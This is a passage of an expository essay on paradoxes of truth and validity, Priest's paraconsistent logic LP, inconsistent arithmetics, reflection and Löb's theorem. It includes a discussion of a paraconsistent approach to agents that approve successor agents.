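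The first excluded rule is also safe when it refers to a different library. Given any valid library, Aitken and Barrett build a stronger one with the rule "if the first library can deduce B from A, then from A infer B". The stronger library can also refute some false statement C that the first cannot, so it deduces ⊥ from C even though "the first library can deduce ⊥ from C" is false. Field's two cases both appear here in a form that a computer could run. A library has validity proof but not validity detachment for its own deductions, and the stronger library has only validity detachment for the deductions of the weaker one.

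### Rules about rules

A theory has rules that lead from sentences to sentences and rules that lead from one fact about what follows to another. Logicians call the second kind, which includes cut, meta-inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that a predicate expresses a theory's validity only if the theory can use it to state these rules too. For the simplest case of cut, Val(A, C) would have to follow from Val(A, B) and Val(B, C).

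Some theories that solve the validity Curry paradox do not meet this demand, including some that restrict contraction and some that give up cut. The encyclopedia cites work by Eduardo Barrio, Lucas Rosenblatt and Diego Tajer, by Ulf Hlobil, and by Rosenblatt alone.

The affine theory shows how the failure can arise, if Val(A, B) is again T(A) → T(B). A reasoner in this theory may reuse its theorems, so whenever A has a proof, A ∘ A has one too. But the reasoner cannot state this rule with Val, because Val(⊤, A ∘ A) would have to follow from Val(⊤, A). Since Val(⊤, A) is equivalent to A here, A ∘ A would then follow from A, which is contraction and would make the theory trivial.

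Another approach keeps Val for ordinary arguments and adds a second predicate, Val₁, for rules about rules, a third for rules about those rules, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Porter showed in a 2023 doctoral thesis that a validity Curry paradox can be constructed for Val₁. None of the logical responses to the original paradox, including restrictions on contraction and cut, resolves this one, and similar paradoxes arise for the higher predicates. Affine logic suggests why restricting contraction might not block the new paradox. It limits how often an argument may use a sentence, but once a reasoner has shown that B follows from A, the reasoner may use that result any number of times.

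Barrio and Edson Bezerra (2024) and Federico Pailos (2025) have continued the discussion, which is partly about which solutions treat the paradoxes the same way at every level. Beall and Murzi favoured dropping structural contraction because it would solve the paradoxes of truth and validity together. If each level needs its own restriction, that advantage is much smaller, and the theory has a hierarchy after all.

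## Systems that assert modus ponens but cannot always use it

Field's theory and Beall's theory of 2009 allow unrestricted detachment but cannot assert pseudo modus ponens, (A ∧ (A → B)) → B. Other theories assert this law for all sentences, along with the contraction law. Because they also have transparent truth, they can assert that detachment preserves truth. They block the Curry argument only at its last step, where they do not allow P to be inferred from K and K → P. Some of these theories prove the whole reflection schema for their own proofs, but a reasoner who cannot infer A from Prov(A) and Prov(A) → A may gain little from it.

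### A logic for true contradictions

Priest is a dialetheist, which means that he thinks some contradictions are true. In 1979 he proposed a logic for this view, LP, short for "Logic of Paradox". A sentence in LP can be true, false or both. It holds if it is true or both, and an argument is valid if its conclusion holds whenever all its premises do. "Not", "and" and "or" work as they do in Meyer's three-valued models of relevant arithmetic, so the negation of a sentence that is both is also both. In this section A → B means "not-A or B", which has these values:

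| A → B | B true | B both | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | true | both | false |
| A both | true | both | both |
| A false | true | true | true |

The Liar, L, is both true and false. Take the premises L and L → (0 = 1). The first holds because L is true. The second means "not-L or 0 = 1", which holds because L is also false. But 0 = 1 is only false, so detachment has led from premises that hold to an untrue conclusion.

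Pseudo modus ponens still holds in this example. L ∧ (L → 0 = 1) is both true and false, and a conditional from a sentence that is both to one that is only false is itself both, which is enough for the law to hold. It holds in every other case too, because LP has the same valid sentences as classical logic. LP does, however, lack some of classical logic's valid arguments. Priest (2017), in *What If?*, connects this difference with Lewis Carroll's dialogue in which a tortoise accepts an argument's premises, and a conditional linking them to the conclusion, but still declines to draw the conclusion. Priest takes the dialogue to show that inference is an action, and that accepting truths, however many, does not amount to performing it.

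A Curry sentence K for 0 = 1 must have the same value as K → 0 = 1. The last column of the table shows that only the value "both" meets this requirement. K and K → 0 = 1 then hold but 0 = 1 does not, so the Curry argument fails at its final use of modus ponens.

*What If?* explores this treatment of truth at length without advocating it. In most of his other work, Priest uses a separate conditional that detaches but does not contract, as do most defenders of unrestricted principles about truth. The simpler treatment handles the Liar and Curry's paradox in the same way, by calling the paradoxical sentence both true and false. This matters to Priest because he thinks paradoxes of the same kind should have the same kind of solution.

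The simpler proposal makes it harder to endorse claims one cannot list. Suppose a reasoner says that all the infinitely many axioms of Peano arithmetic are true. It can infer that "0 is not a successor" is true. But if its only principle about truth is T(A) ↔ A, it cannot conclude that 0 is not a successor, because that step uses detachment. Priest's remedy is to make truth transparent with a rule that lets A and T(A) replace each other without any conditional. The resulting theory is not trivial, but adding similar rules for what names refer to brings back an old paradox about a term that refers to one more than its own referent. The paradox was harmless when the principle about reference was stated with a conditional, because the reasoner could not use detachment.

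### Merging numbers

Priest's *In Contradiction* constructs inconsistent theories of arithmetic by treating different numbers as the same. Suppose we leave 0 to 9 alone and merge all the numbers from 10 onwards into one object that has every property any of them had. Then 10 = 11 is true because 10 and 11 are now the same object, but it is also false because that object keeps 10's property of differing from 11. Small sums are unaffected, so 2 + 2 = 4 is only true and 2 + 2 = 5 is only false.

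The Collapsing Lemma states that a merger of this kind never takes a value away from a sentence, though it may add one, provided that the merger respects successor, addition and multiplication. Its proof works upwards from the simplest sentences:

1. An equation that was true of some numbers is true of the objects that now contain them, and the same goes for an equation that was false.
2. If "not", "and" and "for every x" receive sentences with additional values, their results may gain values but cannot lose any.
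3. So every sentence, however complex, keeps the value it had.

Each truth of ordinary arithmetic was true before the merger, so it is still true afterwards, though it may also be false. The theory of everything that holds after the merger therefore contains every truth of ordinary arithmetic. It is inconsistent, since it contains both 10 = 11 and 10 ≠ 11, but it is not trivial, since it does not contain 0 = 1.

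The theory is also decidable, because a program can check a claim about every number by trying only eleven objects. No consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic is decidable, and none with axioms that a program can list is complete. Gödel's first theorem shows that a sufficiently strong theory with such axioms is incomplete or inconsistent, and Priest accepts inconsistency.

Other mergers leave the first n numbers unmerged and merge the rest into a cycle. Meyer's model with the numbers modulo 2 is the case where n is 0 and the cycle has length two. Priest conjectured that essentially all models of this kind come from merging the elements of a classical model, but Paris and Sirokofskich (2008) refuted this in *On LP-models of arithmetic*.

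Priest argues that it is hard to refute all the inconsistent arithmetics without begging the question, though he does not say which of them might be correct. Someone who accepts one of these theories agrees with every true statement a classical mathematician makes, including "there is no greatest number", and differs only by asserting more.

### A proof of the whole reflection schema

Let Prov(A) be an arithmetical formula that is true, on the ordinary numbers, of exactly the sentences in such a theory. Here "not-Prov(A) or A" is the reflection schema, and the theory contains every instance of it for a simple reason:

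- If the theory contains A, it contains "not-Prov(A) or A", because the second half holds.
- If it does not contain A, then not-Prov(A) is true on the ordinary numbers. The theory contains all such truths, so the first half holds.

One instance is Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Löb's theorem fails because it would then give 0 = 1, which the theory does not contain.

The theory also contains its own Gödel sentence G, which is equivalent to "G has no proof". If G were true on the ordinary numbers, the theory would contain it, so G would have a proof and would be false. G is therefore false on the ordinary numbers, so it has a proof. Not-G is then true on the ordinary numbers, so the theory contains not-G as well. Priest gives a shorter argument for any notion of proof that obeys reflection and necessitation. The instance of reflection for G is "G has no proof, or G". Each half is equivalent to G, so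 G follows. Necessitation then gives Prov(G), which is equivalent to not-G.

Priest thinks the second argument supports true contradictions, since he takes both principles to be part of the meaning of "prove". *Can Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem be a Ground for Dialetheism?* objects that a Gödel sentence is both true and false only in inconsistent models, so anyone who uses it as evidence for true contradictions has already assumed that arithmetic has such models. This objection has force against an appeal to the merged theories, but less against the argument from meaning, which does not mention models.

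In the example with eleven objects, the reflection schema gives someone who uses the theory no information. Any usual coding gives each sentence a number above 9, and the theory treats all those numbers as one. Some sentences have proofs and others do not, so the merged number has both properties. The theory therefore contains both Prov(A) and not-Prov(A) for every sentence A, and the reflection schema holds because not-Prov(A) always does. Starting the merger at a much larger number gives short sentences separate codes, but the problem remains for longer ones.

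The same fact shows that the theory in this example contains its Henkin sentence H, which is equivalent to the statement that H is provable. Diagonalization constructs H as a statement that a certain sentence is provable, and in this example every such statement is both true and false. In his 2021 essay for Inference, Priest said that nobody knew whether inconsistent arithmetics of this kind prove their Henkin sentences, and the general question still appears to be open. The argument here does not cover a theory that keeps the code number of H separate from the others.

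Stewart Shapiro approached the matter from axioms instead of models. His system PA★, from *Incompleteness and inconsistency* (2002), adds Priest's account of truth to ordinary Peano arithmetic. It has its own truth predicate, and it proves its own soundness and its own Gödel sentence, G. Shapiro thinks a dialetheist may welcome these results but will find others less welcome. One difficulty is that the proof of G has some code number n, and a program can check that n codes a proof of G, but G implies that no number does. The system therefore contradicts itself about the result of one particular calculation, and it is very hard to believe that both answers are right.

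### A paraconsistent tiling agent

*Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)*, posted in April 2015 on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for research on the theory of AI agents, applies LP to the problem of an agent that must approve a successor like itself. Its agent reasons in PA⋆, a version of Peano arithmetic based on LP, and takes an action a if it can prove a → G, where G means "the goal is achieved". PA⋆ proves the reflection schema for itself, so the parent and its successors could all use the same theory instead of a descending tower of theories that get weaker with each generation.

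A commenter asked whether a proof in PA⋆ that an action achieves the goal ever guarantees that it does. The procrastination paradox shows that such proofs can be wrong. Perhaps everything PA⋆ proves within some restricted class of sentences is true of the ordinary numbers. Without such a class, the commenter saw no assurance that an agent using PA⋆ would do better than one using a classical theory with an axiom asserting its own consistency, which is inconsistent and therefore proves that every action achieves the goal.

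In reply to other points, the author said that almost everything of interest in PA⋆ is consistent, but did not identify a safe class of sentences. The commenter had suggested, without much hope, sentences of the form "for all n, n has property F", where a computer can check each case. This class is not safe in a theory that proves its own Gödel sentence. That sentence has the same form, "for all n, n does not code a proof of this sentence", and is false if the theory proves it. PA⋆ appears to be such a theory. Fallenstein's theories, whose restricted reflection covers sentences of this form, prove only truths.

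The second objection concerns an agent that can prove both a → G and a → ¬G. The draft suggested what the agent might do "upon realizing the contradiction". In another comment, a reader pointed out that the agent's design includes no step for noticing contradictions. The agent searches for a proof of a → G and acts when it finds one, even if it could also prove a → ¬G. The commenter considered a stricter condition for action, (a → G) ∧ ¬(a → ¬G), but expected it to bring back many of the old difficulties, because "consistently" is hard to express in a paraconsistent logic. The author thought the condition might work, since it only requires G to be true and not also false, and LP has a truth value for that.

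The commenter's suspicion was right, at least for LP's own conditional. ¬(a → ¬G) is equivalent to a ∧ G, which holds when a is true and G is both. The stricter condition therefore still lets the agent act when it can also prove that the goal will not be achieved. No other condition built from LP's connectives can hold when G is only true and fail when G is both, because Priest proves that a sentence that holds continues to hold if some of its parts change from "true" to "both".

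When someone asked which step of Löb's proof fails in PA⋆, the author offered two guesses. The first was that pseudo modus ponens fails in LP. With LP's own conditional, however, that law is valid and the rule of modus ponens fails. The guess does fit theories such as Field's, whose conditional obeys the rule. The second guess, which the author thought more likely, was that logics of provability based on LP lack the necessary self-referential sentences. But arithmetic supplies those by diagonalization, however the conditional is treated. In the merged arithmetic with eleven objects, if A is 0 = 1, the first eleven lines of the proof in the section on Peano arithmetic hold, and only line 12, the last use of modus ponens, does not.

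Even with the reflection schema, the parent may be unable to approve a successor. To do so, it has to combine two claims: if the successor takes action b, then the theory proves Good(b), and if the theory proves Good(b), then Good(b). A classical parent lacks the second claim because of Löb's theorem. In LP the parent has both claims, but they do not imply that b is good if the successor takes it. Suppose the successor takes b, b is not good, and "the theory proves Good(b)" is both true and false. Then both claims hold, but the conclusion is false. The parent can reach the conclusion only if its theory's claims about provability are consistent, and the reflection schema makes those claims contradictory.

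### Ripley's theory without chaining

David Ripley's 2013 theory keeps transparent truth and every classically valid argument, including detachment. We can describe it with the three values of LP and a different standard of validity, under which an argument is valid unless its premises can all be simply true while its conclusion is simply false. The argument from L and L → 0 = 1 to 0 = 1 meets this standard because each premise is both true and false.

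No classically valid argument fails the test. If one did, some assignment of values would make its premises simply true and its conclusion simply false. We could then replace each "both" among the simplest sentences with "true". Priest's result about LP's connectives implies that this would leave the values of the premises and conclusion unchanged. The new assignment would therefore be a classical counterexample, which a classically valid argument cannot have.

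Let K be a Curry sentence for 0 = 1, so that K is both true and false. K is then a theorem, because a theorem on this standard only has to avoid being simply false. 0 = 1 follows from K, because K is not simply true. But 0 = 1 is simply false, so it is not a theorem. The theory proves K, and proves 0 = 1 from K, but cannot join the two proofs. Field points out that the usual Curry argument tacitly joins proofs in this way at its end. Strictly, detachment is the rule that P follows from the premises K and K → P. To assert P outright, one has to replace those premises with their proofs, which is an application of cut.

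The theory also keeps conditional proof, so it can assert of each valid argument that it preserves truth, without using fusion or counting premises. No theory discussed so far does this while keeping all of classical logic's valid arguments. The tradeoff is that the reasoner cannot always use what it has proved as a premise.

Ripley defends this limit by treating proofs as constraints on what a person may accept and reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, someone who has proved A, and has proved B from A, can still coherently reject B by not accepting A. They cannot deny A, but they do not build on it. This is a reasonable way to treat a Curry sentence, but it works less well as a general account of proof, because mathematicians prove lemmas in order to build on them.

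Few lemmas cause trouble in practice, because chaining through a lemma is unsafe only when the lemma might be both true and false. A sentence about numbers that does not contain the truth predicate is either true or false but not both, so a reasoner can safely use it as a premise if it is true. Ordinary mathematics can therefore proceed as usual.

Löb's proof relies on the principle that if a theory proves A → B and A, then it proves B. The principle is false of Ripley's theory, which proves K → 0 = 1 and K but not 0 = 1. The usual proof therefore does not rule out a reflection principle that covers every sentence. The principle Löb's proof relies on does hold for sentences about numbers alone. If the theory contains enough arithmetic to prove this restricted version, Löb's argument presumably still applies to those sentences, including 0 = 1.

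### Beall's theory without detachment

By 2015 Beall had given up the conditional in his earlier theory that obeyed modus ponens. Ripley still holds that B follows from A if A → B is a theorem, but Beall denies even this. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that he replaces it with a weaker principle about which combinations of A, B and A → B a person may accept and reject.

LP contains a principle that can do this work. From A and A → B, it follows that either B holds or A is both true and false:

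A, A → B ⊢ B ∨ (A ∧ ¬A)

Someone who accepts the premises cannot coherently reject both disjuncts of the conclusion, B and the contradiction. If they reject the contradiction, as people nearly always do, they have reason to accept B. If A is the Liar or a Curry sentence, they can accept the contradiction without accepting B. Logic allows either option, and the choice depends on what the person thinks about A.

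Priest recovers detachment by turning this choice into a default. One infers B from A and A → B unless there is reason to think that A is inconsistent. The logic LPm makes this precise by considering only the models of the premises with as few contradictions as possible. Priest proved that, for languages with finitely many predicates and no function symbols, a theory is trivial in this stronger logic only if it is already trivial in LP. He compares a conditional to a promise. Having promised to return a weapon is normally a reason to return it, but not if the owner now plans to commit murder with it.

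The four positions give different parts of modus ponens:

| | Field (2008), Beall (2009) | Priest's LP, Beall (2015) | Ripley (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts (A ∧ (A → B)) → B for all A and B | No | Yes | Yes |
| B follows from A and A → B | Yes | No | Yes |
| If A and A → B are theorems, so is B | Yes | No | No |
| The Curry sentence K for 0 = 1 is a theorem | No | Yes | Yes |

Default detachment works well for a reasoner who meets contradictions only in rare sentences about truth, but less well with the reflection schema. Priest acknowledges that someone who has proved Prov(A) and Prov(A) → A can infer A at best by default. He adds that most systems of proof give no reason to think their claims about provability contradictory, though the ordinary notion of proof does give such a reason. In a theory like the one with eleven objects, which asserts both Prov(A) and its negation for every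 A, a default is useless because the reasoner always has a reason not to draw the inference.

Suppose "this argument is valid" means that in every interpretation, if the premises hold, then the conclusion holds, with "if" read as the conditional of LP. Then someone who knows that an argument is valid and that its premises hold still cannot detach the claim that its conclusion holds, so even using a valid argument would rest on a default. Priest accepts this consequence as workable but notes that one can avoid it by taking the definition to describe which arguments are valid rather than to give the meaning of "valid".

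### Theories justified by reasoning they disown

Weber raises a different objection to Priest in a letter to Inference. We know from the Collapsing Lemma that inconsistent arithmetics contain every truth of ordinary arithmetic. The lemma's proof is an induction, which establishes a base case and a step from each case to the next, then applies modus ponens to reach the conclusion. If Priest gives up modus ponens, this proof is invalid by his own account. In Weber's view, relying on modus ponens to show that we can do without it is no better than Gödel's apparent reliance on the soundness of proof to show that soundness is unprovable.

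Weber also doubts that these arithmetics prove their theorems in the sense that interested Priest. Someone outside such a theory can see that a given truth holds in it. But the theory does not allow the line-by-line deduction of ordinary mathematics, because it lacks detachment, which would carry the reasoning from one line to the next. The reflection schema was supposed to capture what "prove" means, but "provable" has become a technical notion of another kind.

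*Paraconsistent Logic for Dialethic Arithmetics* (Tedder 2014) fills part of this gap by adding a new conditional to LP. It gives two equivalent proof systems for the extended logic and axioms for arithmetics of this kind. But if the new conditional detaches and obeys the contraction law, adding a transparent truth predicate makes the theory trivial by Curry's paradox. Supplying real deductions therefore leads back to the choice that Priest had hoped to avoid.

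In *What If?*, Priest had answered a similar charge from Toby Meadows, who objected to his using standard set theory to defend an inconsistent one. Priest replied that the argument would be viciously circular if he meant it as a justification, but that he meant only to show that his position makes sense on its own terms, as logicians do when they use a rule to prove that same rule sound. He could say the same about the Collapsing Lemma, and add that default detachment is legitimate wherever the mathematics is consistent.

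This reply is fair, but it sets a low standard. The merged arithmetic with eleven objects contains the statement that 0 = 1 has no proof in it, and it also contains the statement that 0 = 1 has a proof. Because a theory can contain both statements, containing the first is no evidence that it is reliable. The evidence that the merged arithmetic is not trivial comes from ordinary reasoning outside it.

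Field calls the general difficulty the "hypocrisy problem". People who think the correct logic is weaker than classical logic should not be content to develop their theory of it using steps that only classical logic allows, but the work is harder without those steps. One response Field considers, without committing to it, is to let the notion of validity obey classical logic even when the language it describes does not.

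Field applies the point to contraction-free theories as well. He says that if Beall and Murzi's argument were about this problem, they would need to give an account of their logic in a language that itself restricts contraction, and they do not attempt one. Weber insists in his letter that anyone pursuing a project of this kind must not disown their own methods. This applies to restricting contraction as much as to dropping detachment.

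How much a theory's defender has to justify depends on where the theory departs from classical logic. In the affine theory of truth, contraction can hold for every sentence that does not contain the truth predicate. The proof that the theory is not trivial is about finite proofs and their sizes, and does not use that predicate. A defender can therefore reuse premises freely throughout the proof, as in classical logic, without breaking any rule they accept. Field, Ripley and Beall can make the same defence, since their logics also treat sentences without the truth predicate classically. Priest cannot make it as easily if he holds that arithmetic itself is inconsistent, because his arithmetic then describes proofs and sentences inconsistently.

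Even Ghosh's Contraction Free Arithmetic, which weakens reasoning about numbers themselves, might be able to partly justify itself. It permits contraction for any statement that a finite search can settle, and much of the reasoning about the sizes of proofs uses only such statements. But it also permits contraction for its provability predicate, so it probably cannot have the reflection schema. A theory whose provability predicate did not contract could have the schema, but its defenders could not use classical reasoning to argue about what it proves.
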